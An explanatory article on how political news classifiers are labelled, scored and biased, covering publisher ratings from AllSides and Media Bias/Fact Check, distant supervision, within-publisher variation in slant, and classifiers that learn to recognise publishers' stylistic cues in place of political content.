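# Political bias in news classifiers: where it comes from, how it is detected and how far it can be reduced

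## What does a political news classifier do, and in what sense can it be biased?

A political news classifier is a computer program that assigns a political leaning, usually left, centre or right, to a news article or to the news organisation or website that published it. The program learns its rules from articles already labelled with a leaning, and its builders adjust it until its answers match the labels. Those labels mostly come from companies that rate whole publishers, so a program can score well by learning to recognise Fox News or CNN without learning what makes an argument conservative or liberal. To tell when this happens, one has to know what goes into the program, what comes out, and who assigned the labels.

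A classifier for single articles takes the text and assigns it to one of three classes. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, set up the task in a form that later researchers have reused. An encoder turns the article into a vector (a long list of numbers), a final layer turns the vector into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Their stronger encoder was BERT, a language model from Google. It could process at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it missed the end of long articles. Before training, they removed author and publisher names because these could reveal the class.

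To classify a whole publisher, one can label its articles and add up the results, or instead use information about the publisher, such as its Wikipedia page or the profiles of its Twitter followers. Adding up labels is simple but crude. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a study of the text used to train large language models, counts a publisher as left-leaning if it has more articles labelled left than right, ignoring neutral ones. By that rule, 74 of the study's 94 publishers lean left and 20 lean right. The rule treats a publisher with 51 left articles and 49 right ones the same as one with 100 left articles and no right ones.

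The same study used its classifier to examine whether language models take in more left-leaning than right-leaning text. To check the classifier, the researchers matched web documents to the 94 publishers. In RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages for training such models, left-leaning publishers supplied 1.34% of documents and right-leaning ones 0.22%. The Media Bias Detector at the University of Pennsylvania uses language models to annotate hundreds of articles a day for researchers, journalists, advocates and ordinary readers.

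News aggregators could also use political classifiers. The Columbia Journalism Review lists Ground News, Tangle, The Flip Side and Freespoke among the services that show readers articles with political labels, and a classifier could label articles that no person has rated. Recommendation systems could use these labels too. Kamal, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, worry about systems that recommend Fox News to conservatives and CNN to liberals, and they want article labels so that a system can mix the two. In any of these uses, a wrong label can affect what people read or what researchers conclude.

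### Who decides what is left and what is right

Two American organisations supply most of the ratings that matter here. AllSides, a company founded in 2012, lists over 2,400 rated sources on its *Media Bias* page. It sorts them into Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right, and its stated aim is to capture the average judgment of all Americans. AllSides relies mainly on two methods:

- In an Editorial Review, six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right look at a publisher's homepage, headlines and articles, discuss what they find, and each give a number from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right).
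- In a Blind Bias Survey, ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles with the branding removed. AllSides averages the answers within each political group first and then across the groups, so a crowd of liberals cannot outvote everyone else.

A single reviewer may set an initial rating, and AllSides sometimes takes outside research into account. Votes from website visitors can trigger a new review but do not change a rating. Where several reviews exist, AllSides generally averages them and gives older ones less weight. A review from 15 months ago counts for 55%, and one from 24 months ago for 10%. The category is based on the resulting score. Center runs from −0.99 to +0.99, so Reuters, at −0.8, falls just within that range.

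Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, uses human reviewers to score publishers for bias. Under its *Methodology*, in force since January 2025, a reviewer must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, then score the publisher from −10 to +10 in four categories. Economic ideology counts for 35%, social values for 35%, balance in straight news reporting for 15% and editorial bias for 15%. In the site's example, a publisher receives scores of −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0, which give a weighted total of about −4.25, or "Left-Center".

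Under those weights, a publisher that scores −5 on economics, social values and editorials but a neutral 0 on news reporting also gets an overall rating of −4.25. The rating is a fair summary of what the publisher stands for but a poor guide to any particular news story it publishes.

The scale is also American. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that its ratings mainly fit United States politics and that "liberal" means something else abroad. Even on its own scoring sheet, "Classical Liberalism" scores +5 on economics, to the right, while "Progressive Liberalism" scores −7.5 on social values, to the left. Some of the left–right distinction does hold in many countries, according to research cited by the philosopher Uwe Peters (2022) in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which links the left with equality and state intervention and the right with tradition and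 freer markets. But Baly and colleagues warn that the three-way division does not match across countries even within the West, so a classifier trained on American ratings learns, at best, how the division works in American politics.

### From ratings to training labels

The easiest way to turn ratings into training data is to copy a publisher's rating to every article it has issued. Researchers call this distant supervision because the label doesn't come from reading the article itself, and the resulting labels are publisher-level. A 2019 contest on detecting "hyperpartisan" news, meaning news with blind allegiance to one side, used such labels on a large scale. The version of its dataset described on TensorFlow's *hyperpartisan news detection* page has 600,000 training articles that carry their publisher's label, from either Media Bias/Fact Check or BuzzFeed journalists. A separate part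 of the dataset has article-level labels from crowd workers, and the organisers kept only the articles on which the workers agreed.

Labels for individual articles are much rarer because people have to read each article to assign them. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) gathered news datasets with AllSides ratings and treated only two as having article-level labels. In the rest, each article had simply been given its publisher's label.

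Copying loses information in two further ways. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) merges Lean Left into left and Lean Right into right to get three classes. A publisher at −1.0 then shares a label with one at −6.0, while Reuters, at −0.8, counts as neutral. The same study also applies each publisher's current rating to articles going back to 2010, because it had no history of past ratings. AllSides (2026) reports that in December 2025 a panel of six reviewers read 15 headlines and 7 articles from The Bulwark, and the company moved the site from Lean Right to Left. Anyone who rebuilt a dataset this way afterwards would relabel The Bulwark's whole archive from right to left, although the articles had not changed.

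### The AllSides dataset

Much of the research on publisher recognition uses one collection of articles, which Baly and colleagues downloaded from AllSides. For each big story, the site puts articles from the left, centre and right next to one another. This suited their purpose because a classifier cannot simply learn that articles about immigration come from the right if every topic has all three leanings. They report 34,737 articles from 73 publishers on 109 topics, of which 12,003 (about 35%) are left, 9,743 (28%) centre and 12,991 (37%) right. They describe the labels as article-level, although only 3.11% of the labels differ from their publisher's label.

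In this dataset, "centre" means centrist politics. Baly and colleagues say explicitly that it does not mean the absence of politics, as in a football report. Media Bias/Fact Check calls its middle category "Least Biased", which is a different idea. The shares of left, right and centre articles in the dataset also don't describe American news as a whole. For *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023) collected 21,747 articles from the same AllSides roundups in November 2022, and 47% were classed as left, 33% as right and 20% as centre.

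The released files of the Baly dataset hold 37,554 articles, 2,817 more than the dataset's paper reports. Kamal and colleagues count that many, from 389 publishers, and the description released with the files, which Google Dataset Search reproduces, gives the same total. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Structure and Style*, also note that the paper and the files differ significantly. They removed 425 publishers with fewer than 50 articles each and merged entries that the files list separately, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)".

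The 316 additional publishers average about nine additional articles each, so the paper may have left out many very small publishers. And 389 may be lower than 425 because Kamal and colleagues counted web domains, while Hong and colleagues apparently counted names. Nobody involved seems to have confirmed either explanation. The test sets also differ. The paper describes 1,200 articles from 12 publishers, but for the released version Hong and colleagues list 1,300 articles from 7 left, 4 centre and 18 right publishers. Scores reported in the paper and scores computed from the released files are therefore based on different test sets.

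### How to score a classifier

Researchers first divide a dataset into three parts. The program learns from the training set, and the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set. They keep the test set aside until the end, because a program can memorise its training articles and still fail on new ones. Another important decision is whether the test articles must also come from publishers that are not in the training set.

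Suppose a classifier labels 20 test articles, of which 8 are left, 4 centre and 8 right (the figures are invented):

| True leaning | Predicted left | Predicted centre | Predicted right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Centre | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Here that is 6 + 2 + 6 = 14 out of 20, or 70%.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class counts equally, however few articles it has. The F1 for a class is twice the number of articles the program correctly put in that class, divided by the number it put there plus the number that belong there. For left, that is 12 / (9 + 8) = 0.71. For centre it is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50, and for right 12 / (7 + 8) = 0.80, so the macro-F1 is 0.67. This measure helps expose programs that simply guess the most common label. On their test set, Baly and colleagues found that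 a program that gives every article that label gets 41.67% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 19.61 out of 100, because it scores zero on two of the three classes.

Mean absolute error takes the order of the classes into account. Code left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, and write *y* for the true label of an article and *ŷ* for the predicted one. Then

MAE = (1/N) Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|

where N is the number of articles. Calling a left article centre costs 1, and calling a right article left costs 2. The table has four mistakes of the first size and two of the second, so the error is (4 + 4) / 20 = 0.40. Lower is better.

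The table also shows that the classifier makes different kinds of mistakes on left and right articles, which none of these numbers measure. It labels two left articles as centre, but two right articles as left. It looks even-handed because it gets six of eight articles right on each side.

### Three things people call bias

Media bias is slant in the news itself, such as loaded wording, omitted facts or a choice of stories that favours one side. A classifier should measure this slant without adding any of its own, and even a perfect classifier would find plenty of it.

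Algorithmic political bias is systematic error in the classifier's own political judgments, and the term covers two faults. One is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is supposed to mean. The standard example is the publisher's identity, and Kamal and colleagues use the term in this sense. The other fault is unequal error, where the classifier makes more errors, or worse ones, on one political side than on the other.

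A classifier can have either fault without the other. For example, one might use only the newsletter notice at the foot of each article to identify the publisher, then return that publisher's rating. Suppose it is tested on 100 left and 100 right articles from publishers it knows, and five on each side depart from their publisher's usual line. It would classify 95 correctly on each side, so its errors would be equal even though it had not assessed the politics of any article.

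A second hypothetical classifier bases its answers on an article's arguments, not its publisher. Its training set held thousands of left-wing articles on every subject but only a few hundred right-wing ones, nearly all about taxes. It classifies 90 of the left-wing test articles correctly but only 70 of the right-wing ones, because it misses conservative arguments about schools or religion. Disguising the publisher would not change its answers, so it would pass a test for publisher recognition. Equally, removing the shortcut from the first classifier does not guarantee that its errors will stay balanced.

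Peters gives the fullest philosophical account of algorithmic political bias, and it fits the sense of bias as unequal error better. He defines it as occurring when a system's output violates a moral or social standard, so that it unfairly favours or disadvantages a person, group or piece of content because of political orientation. One of his examples is a program that sorts people into academics and non-academics. Marxists are a minority among American professors, so the program is trained on few examples of Marxist academics and is more likely to misclassify the next one. A difference in error rates between Marxists and everyone else would be evidence of bias. On this account, a program is not biased merely because it detects someone's political orientation.

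His other main example looks more like a shortcut. A hiring program learns that few chief executives in Silicon Valley are conservative, and marks conservative applicants down. That program uses politics as an illegitimate clue to something else, whereas a news classifier that takes a shortcut uses the publisher as an illegitimate clue to politics. A classifier that labels every article by its publisher, left and right alike, is unreliable, but it does not obviously treat one side unfairly. It would start to do so if, for instance, it recognised left-wing publishers more easily than right-wing ones.

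Peters describes three ways such bias can get in: people mislabel the training data, the sample leaves some groups out, or the data are accurate but reproduce an existing inequality. He thinks the first is especially likely with politics, because social norms restrain political prejudice much less than prejudice about race or gender. In an experiment he cites, by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, most participants gave a scholarship to the student from their own party even when the other student had better grades. Those participants were choosing between people, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that people labelling news articles would show the same bias. AllSides warns that if only liberals rated a left-wing publisher, they might well call it centrist because its views would match their own.

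## How well does a publisher's rating describe its individual articles?

Distant supervision gives each article its publisher's rating, on the assumption that the two lean the same way. The rating is an average, so even an accurate one can describe individual articles poorly if they vary a lot. In 2019, for example, the *New York Times* ran columns by both Paul Krugman, who is on the left, and Bret Stephens, who is on the right. Distant supervision would give their columns the same label.

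In *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) built a set of hand-labelled articles to test three assumptions: that labellers' own politics do not affect the labels, that articles share their publisher's leaning, and that a publisher leans the same way on every topic. They warned that all three could be invalid even for a small dataset. A much larger study has since measured how far articles differ from their publisher's leaning.

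### How much articles vary within a publisher

For *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) hired two raters with graduate degrees to score 3,759 articles. The researchers drew the articles at random from about a million pieces on politics and public affairs that roughly 100 of the most-visited American publishers put online in 2019. The raters saw each article's title and text but not the publisher's name or the web address. They scored it from −3 (very left-wing) to +3 (very right-wing), considering its vocabulary, its closeness to either party's position and the issues it stressed. They disagreed about the direction of slant for 6% of the articles, which a third person then rated too.

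Errors by the raters make articles look more varied than they are, so the researchers corrected for them. Write *s* for an article's true slant, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the two raters' errors. The two ratings are then

*r*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *r*₂ = *s* + *e*₂

If the errors are unrelated to the slant and to each other, the covariance of the two ratings (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) equals the variance of the true slant, *s*, across articles. Differences between publishers account for 30% of that variance, and differences between articles from the same publisher account for the other 70%.

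Knowing the publisher therefore helps only modestly in guessing an article's slant. The typical error from guessing the publisher's average is 84% (the square root of 0.70) of the error from guessing the average of all articles.

The researchers also trained a language model on the ratings and used it to score all million or so articles. By its scores, the average Fox News article is 0.88 points to the right of the average *New York Times* article. Yet at least half of each publisher's articles are neutral or lean the opposite way from the publisher's average, so a dataset that labels every *Times* article left and every Fox article right would mislabel at least half of them. Within the *Times*, the average columns of Krugman and of David Brooks, a more conservative colleague, are almost as far apart as the averages of the two publishers.

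Much of the variation comes from mixing opinion with reporting. Opinion pieces make up 22% of the articles, and 43% of them score 2 or more in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. National news is also more slanted than local or international news. How well a publisher's rating fits a dataset will therefore depend partly on the dataset's mix of opinion, national news and other reporting.

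The 70% might be somewhat lower for a different set of publishers. Braghieri and colleagues left out Daily Kos and The Daily Wire, among others, because their software apparently failed to capture the full text of the articles. Both sites are strongly partisan, and including them would probably have increased the share due to differences between publishers.

A smaller dataset shows the same pattern among articles about the same events. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), researchers chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article on each from Fox News, the *New York Times* and HuffPost. Human annotators labelled each article's leaning. According to *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020), they labelled 50 of the 100 Fox articles right, as well as 10 from HuffPost, the most liberal of the three publishers. Labelling every Fox article "right" because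 of its publisher would therefore have been wrong for half of them.

*Context in Informational Bias Detection* (van den Berg and Markert, 2020) reprints a sentence from a Fox report in which Michael Bloomberg compares himself with Donald Trump and adds that he "didn't start it with a million-dollar check from my father". Annotators marked the sentence as biased. Fox was reporting what a critic of Trump had said, as any news organisation might, so its article included his criticism.

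Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that a publisher can be rated "centre" for two reasons. Its articles may all be neutral, or it may lean left on some topics and right on others so that the two cancel out. Suppose a publisher scores +5 on economics, −5 on social values and 0 on the rest under the Media Bias/Fact Check method. Its overall rating would be zero, but a centre label would be wrong for its articles on taxes and abortion.

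### What does the 3.11% figure mean?

The AllSides dataset seems to contradict all this, since only 1,080 of its articles (3.11%) are labelled differently from their publisher. Baly and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind distant supervision generally holds, although there are many exceptions. Whether they are right depends on where the labels came from.

They write that AllSides labels individual articles through blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), who use the same dataset in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, also say that the labels are article annotations, not publisher-level ones. *Qbias* gives a different account for its own collection of AllSides articles, saying that four expert annotators tagged each article.

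The other possibility is that AllSides attached its publisher ratings to the articles, and there are good reasons to believe this. AllSides rates publishers through blind surveys and editorial reviews, and the web page that Baly and colleagues cite for how the articles were labelled describes those methods. It also seems unlikely that a small company ran surveys and review panels on almost 35,000 separate articles. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), which uses 9,982 AllSides roundups, describes each as coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. It too uses the publisher ratings as its reference point for the slant of articles.

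If AllSides did judge every article, 3.11% is a real error rate for copied labels, but it applies only to the kind of article AllSides picks. Its editors choose articles to show how each side covered a big story, so they have a reason to prefer articles that are typical of that side. A random sample would probably contain far more articles that don't match their publisher's rating, as the Fox and *Times* results suggest.

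If AllSides copied the articles' labels from their publishers' ratings, almost 97% of them match for that reason, and we can't use the figure to judge how well ratings describe articles. The 1,080 exceptions could also have arisen without anyone reading the articles. Some may have kept an old label after AllSides changed its rating of the publisher. Others may be the work of columnists. In a sample roundup that Baly and colleagues reproduce, AllSides credits one article to NPR but another to the columnist Marc A. Thiessen. If AllSides rates Thiessen separately, his columns can carry a different label from the newspaper that prints them.

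Copying is the more likely explanation, though only AllSides could confirm it. Either way, a classifier trained on these labels could reproduce 96.89% of them using only the name of each article's publisher.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* relies on the 3.11% figure to argue that publisher-derived labels are acceptable in other datasets. If AllSides copied its article labels from its publisher ratings, that argument is circular, because the evidence for using publisher-derived labels would itself come from publisher-derived labels.

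### Do hand-labelled articles train better classifiers?

To find out whether the label errors matter, researchers can train classifiers on each kind of label and test them on hand-labelled articles. The 2019 contest on hyperpartisan news (SemEval-2019 Task 4) allowed this comparison on a large scale. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with publisher-level labels and 1,273 labelled by hand, some of which they kept for testing. *Fine-grained Classification of Political Bias in German News* (Aksenov, Bourgonje and colleagues, 2021) reports that 42 teams submitted valid entries.

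The dataset had almost 600 publisher-labelled articles for every hand-labelled one, and contestants could not train on the hand-labelled ones kept for testing. Even so, Baly and colleagues report that all the top systems did best when they trained only on hand-labelled articles. More data usually helps a classifier, so the labels copied from publishers must have made the systems less accurate.

The comparison favours the hand-labelled articles in one respect. The test articles were labelled the same way, so a system trained on hand-labelled articles also learned how those particular annotators separated hyperpartisan from ordinary news. The task also had only two classes. An extreme publisher still runs plain reports about storms and sports results, and giving every article its publisher's label marks these reports as extreme too. Copying labels for left, centre and right might cause fewer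 errors, or at least different ones.

Yeh made the comparison more systematically. She trained simple classifiers to separate partisan from non-partisan news, once with each kind of label, using the contest's data and a Dutch dataset. She repeated the experiment with several sets of text features so that the result would not depend on one set. Classifiers trained on article-level labels had F1 scores that averaged 10% higher.

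Publisher-level labels gave higher recall, the share of partisan articles that a classifier finds. This is probably because they mark even a partisan publisher's neutral articles as partisan, so a classifier trained on them flags too many articles and raises more false alarms. Yeh concludes that such a classifier can still be useful when missing a partisan article is worse than a false alarm. An editor who checks every flagged article might accept the false alarms, but in a fully automatic system nobody would catch them.

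She also found that how well copied labels can work depends strongly on the choice of publishers, and the Dutch data illustrate why. Dutch publishers had no ready-made ratings, so *DpgMedia2019* (2019) surveyed subscribers about their own politics. It coded the answers from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right) and averaged them for each of 11 publishers. De Volkskrant averaged −0.64, Trouw −0.54 and Het Parool −0.43. The paper labelled these three partisan and the other eight non-partisan.

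On that scale, −1 means plain "left", so even the most partisan of the three has subscribers who are on average only mildly left-wing. Because all three lean the same way, the publisher-level labels give a classifier no right-wing publisher to learn from. A program that learned these labels perfectly would recognise newspapers with somewhat left-leaning subscribers, not partisan articles.

### How far do people agree about a single article?

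Labelling by hand has its own errors, because readers disagree. Braghieri and colleagues employed two raters, whose original scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation rose to 0.72 after the third person's corrections. Both figures are much higher than the 0.23 the same paper cites for an earlier study with crowd workers.

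Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators' own politics. *In Plain Sight* reports that its annotators sometimes marked mentions of a policy they disliked as negative coverage. For instance, a liberal annotator might treat a plain statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as an attack on that politician.

This could be a problem for Braghieri and colleagues, whose two raters both described themselves as weakly liberal. As a check, the researchers compared their model's scores for 512 articles with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right rate each article. The correlation was 0.83. The two scales also put the centre in nearly the same place, since the articles that the model scored as exactly neutral had an average Ad Fontes rating of −0.04. This second result is needed to check for a political tilt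 because the correlation would be the same if the raters had placed every article one point too far to the right.

Publisher-level labels did better in a recent check. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used them to study how a language model's explanations affect people's judgments. To check whether the labels were reasonable, two trained annotators judged 60 short news snippets. They agreed with each other on 91.7% of the snippets. One agreed with the publisher's label on 90.0% and the other on 81.7%.

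Those percentages correspond to 55, 54 and 49 snippets. These counts are consistent only if the annotators agreed with each other but not with the publisher's label on six snippets. Those six are the most likely label errors. On the other five disputed snippets, one annotator agreed with the publisher's label, so the text may have been ambiguous.

With only 60 snippets, the true rate behind the 90.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, and the one behind the 81.7% anywhere from about 70% to 89%. A short snippet also omits most of the article, and people with the same training will tend to agree more than ordinary readers would. Wang and colleagues stress that disagreement about political news often reflects real differences in interpretation and should not be dismissed as noise.

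How well a publisher's rating fits an article can even depend on which part of the article someone reads. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate headlines and articles separately, without giving it the publisher's name. In their 2024 data, covering more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers, headlines often lean more Republican than the text below them. Two annotators could therefore reasonably label the same article differently if one skims the headline and the other reads to the end.

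### Expert ratings and audience ratings

Copied labels also carry over any mistakes in the publisher's rating, and different ways of rating publishers give different results. In *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) compared Media Bias/Fact Check's expert ratings with ratings that other researchers had inferred from a publisher's audience. Those researchers counted the websites that registered Democrats and registered Republicans each shared on Twitter. A site scored −1 if only Democrats shared it and +1 if only Republicans did.

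Rönnback and colleagues sorted these scores into five categories. The audience ratings matched the expert ratings for 46% of the sites that had both. Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories, but the audience ratings put 32 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as left, and 14 that it rates as right, in the middle category.

Experts do not agree with one another much more often. Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides put 57% of 293 shared sites in the same category. Rönnback and colleagues conclude from this that audience ratings are only slightly less reliable than the best ratings people can be expected to give. The comparison is rough because the 46% and the 57% come from different sets of sites. Counting only exact matches also treats "left" and "lean left" as a disagreement. Merging the two categories, as many training datasets do, would remove some of the disagreement.

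Audience ratings may also work better for large publishers. Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores for each of roughly 100 popular publishers, and the averages had a correlation of 0.87 with an older measure based on who shares a publisher's stories on Facebook. Many of the sites that Rönnback and colleagues studied are small and local, and a few enthusiastic users can determine the apparent audience of such a site.

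Rönnback and colleagues then trained models to predict each kind of rating from a publisher's choice of topics, its tone, the length of its articles and similar features. With these features alone, the best model reached 72.3% accuracy on the expert ratings and 59.2% on the audience ratings. Always choosing the most common category would have given 45.4% and 40.8%. The expert ratings may have been easier to predict because they contain fewer errors, or because reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check pay attention to some of the features the models used, such as tone and topic, while audiences share articles for many reasons.

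Audience ratings have a further drawback as labels for text. Newspapers on the left and right print identical reports from news agencies, and Braghieri and colleagues note that an audience-based measure gives the same report different scores depending on who published it. A classifier given only the text would then have to learn to label the same words as both left and right.

Asking the general public to rate publishers creates different problems. Aksenov and colleagues found no article-level labels for German news, so they labelled each of 47,362 articles from 34 publishers with its publisher's rating. The ratings came from a survey in which 1,065 people placed German publishers on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale mixed politics with quality. Its two ends stood for left-wing and right-wing extremism, both including "fake news and conspiracy theories", and the points next to them stood for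 questionable journalistic values. The scale has no suitable point for a publisher with radical politics and careful reporting, and a classifier trained on these ratings could learn to mistake bad journalism for extreme politics.

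## How does a classifier come to recognise the publisher instead of the politics?

A classifier is trained only to match the labels, regardless of how it arrives at its answers. In the AllSides dataset, it can match almost 97% of the labels by working out who published each article and answering with that publisher's leaning.

If AllSides copied the article labels from its publisher ratings, as seems likely, a classifier can score higher by recognising the publisher than by judging the text fairly. Suppose Fox News reports a court ruling without any slant. The article is still labelled "right", so training treats the correct answer, "centre", as an error and pushes the classifier away from it.

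### Why training favours the shortcut

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, explains the problem using ISOT, a popular fake-news dataset. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma treats each article as a combination of content and a publisher's signature, which consists of style, formatting and editorial habits. No publisher in the dataset has both real and fake articles, so a rule based on content and a rule based on the signature can fit the data equally well. The classifier learns whichever rule is easier, which is usually the signature, because a Reuters dateline is much easier to detect than a falsehood.

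Only 3.11% of AllSides articles have a label that differs from their publisher's, so a classifier has few examples from which it could learn to tell politics from publisher. If those labels are left over from old ratings, even these examples would not help it learn about politics.

More data might seem to be the cure. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why it can make things worse. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule that predicts the labels has a total cost in bits of

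cost = *L* + *N* × *d*

where *L* is the length of the rule's own description, *N* is the number of training articles, and *d* is the average number of extra bits needed per article because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule has a small *L* and an accurate one has a small *d*. With few articles, simplicity matters most. With many, accuracy does.

In an example with invented numbers, a rule based on an article's politics takes 50,000 bits to describe and needs an extra 0.6 bits per article. A rule that recognises publishers takes 58,000 bits to describe, because it has to cover dozens of house styles, but needs only 0.2 extra bits per article. With 10,000 articles, the political rule has the smaller total, at 56,000 bits against 60,000. The totals are equal at 20,000 articles, and by 30,000 the publisher rule has the smaller total, at 64,000 bits against 68,000.

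More data helps a classifier learn to recognise politics if politics predicts the labels better than the publisher does. When the labels are copied from publishers, the publisher predicts them better, so with a large enough dataset the classifier learns to recognise the publisher instead. If publishers are also simpler to recognise than politics, this happens with a dataset of any size. That is probably the usual situation, since a newsletter notice that identifies the publisher is far simpler than a political argument.

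Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. Networks classified each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and every image carried a watermark that could reveal its group, much as a newsletter notice reveals a publisher. With a moderate number of images, the networks relied on the digit's shape. With more, they switched to the watermark. The researchers also varied how predictive and how complex the features were, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. News is messier because a single phrase can reveal both the publisher and its politics.

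Recognising the publisher helps a classifier much less when the publisher does not predict the label. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts French news into seven categories, such as sport and the economy. A newspaper like *Le Monde* covers many of these, so recognising it reveals little about an article's category. The researchers tested whether the classifier had memorised the style of *Le Monde* by balancing the publishers' shares of the training data, and found evidence that it had not. The weak link between publisher and category may not be the only reason, because sport and economics also differ in vocabulary much more than left and right do.

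### How far could publisher recognition get a classifier?

Baly and colleagues trained BERT to name the publisher of a news article from 73 possibilities. It was right 80.12% of the time, even though the researchers had already removed the names of authors and publishers from the text. Always naming the most common publisher would have scored 10.21%. BERT's macro-F1 was only 59.72 out of 100, so it must have done much worse on some publishers, presumably those with few articles to learn from.

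BERT could not have identified publishers this accurately from political leaning alone. The most common publisher accounts for 10.21% of the articles, so a program that classified every article's leaning correctly and always chose the largest publisher on that side would be right at most 31% of the time.

Now suppose that a program names the publisher as accurately as BERT did, then looks up that publisher's rating. If all its wrong guesses led to the wrong leaning, and the 3.11% of exceptions were spread evenly, it would get

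0.8012 × 0.9689 ≈ 78%

of the leanings right. But some wrong guesses do no harm. A program that mistakes one left-wing publisher for another still answers "left". If a third of the wrong guesses fall on a publisher with the same leaning, the result is

(0.8012 + 0.1988 / 3) × 0.9689 ≈ 84%.

A third is about chance level, since two articles drawn at random from this dataset have the same label 34% of the time.

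When Baly and colleagues trained BERT to predict political leaning using a random split, it scored 79.83%. A program that could recognise publishers but had no other information about politics could have scored about as well.

The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different test sets. The test set for naming publishers includes all 73 publishers, and large ones dominate it. The test set for predicting leaning has 100 articles from each of 12 publishers. If BERT could name the publisher of only 70% of those articles, the lookup would get about 78% of leanings right, even if a third of the wrong guesses still gave the right leaning.

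The two versions of BERT were also trained for different tasks, so they may have reached similar scores in different ways. The arithmetic shows that recognising publishers could be enough to explain the 79.83%, but not that BERT relied on it. BERT's much lower scores on articles from new publishers suggest that it did.

### What gives a publisher away?

Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, looked for publisher cues in the same dataset. They removed duplicates and articles that were very long or very short, which left 27,327 articles. Their method has four steps:

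1. They trained a program to name the publisher, using only publishers with at least 100 articles. There were 24 of these, and the program was right 84% of the time. It turns each sentence into a vector, then combines these into a vector for the whole article.
2. They gave each sentence a score for how much it contributed to the answer. If *v* is the sentence's vector and *p* is the program's output for the publisher, the score is Σ *vⱼ* × ∂*p*/∂*vⱼ*, summed over all the numbers in the vector. The gradient ∂*p*/∂*vⱼ* measures how much the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The sum is therefore a rough estimate of how much the output would fall without the sentence.
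3. They deleted the sentence with the highest score and ran the program again. They repeated this until the program gave the publisher a probability below 10%.
4. For each publisher, they grouped the deleted sentences by similarity, which gave 17.6 groups per publisher on average.

The repetition in the third step matters because a strong cue can hide a weaker one. If an article ends with a newsletter notice, the program may make little use of the article's punctuation. The punctuation gets a high score only after the notice is removed.

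The cues fall into three types. Some are whole sentences that a website adds to its articles, such as *Politico*'s "You can unsubscribe at any time" or Fox News's offer of coronavirus news "delivered daily to your inbox". Others are templates with a gap to fill, such as NPR's "Update at" followed by a time, or the city names that open many *USA Today* articles. The rest are parts of sentences. Fox News often uses double dashes, and NPR capitalises prepositions such as "On" and "To".

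The *New York Times* and the *Washington Times* both use "Mr." distinctively. Because the first leans left and the second leans right, a classifier cannot infer an article's leaning from "Mr." alone. The classifier would have to combine that word with other evidence, such as other habits of style or the article's politics.

Newsletter notices are easy to delete, but Chun and colleagues think that finding and removing every stylistic cue is impossible. Verma's results on fake news support this view. A simple classifier that adds up weights for words and two-word phrases had an F1 of 0.981 on a cleaned version of the ISOT dataset. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, including "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, and retrained the classifier, its F1 was still 0.926. Reuters probably differs more from the websites in that dataset than one newspaper does from another,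 so deleting words might work somewhat better on political news.

A more powerful model may exploit such cues more fully. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and it beat the best simple classifier on a random split, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. But when the test articles came from different sections and topics, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones), while the simple classifier lost 5.2. These results come from one model and one dataset. Baly and colleagues cite a similar finding for propaganda, where the performance of more powerful models fell more on articles from new publishers.

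Some of the wording that identifies a publisher is also political. In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) looked for phrases that reveal which of about 100 newspapers an article came from. In articles about Black Lives Matter, "riots" appeared about 60 times more often in *PJ Media* than in the *New York Times*. The researchers used no political labels when they arranged the newspapers by their use of such phrases, yet the main pattern matched outside ratings of left and right.

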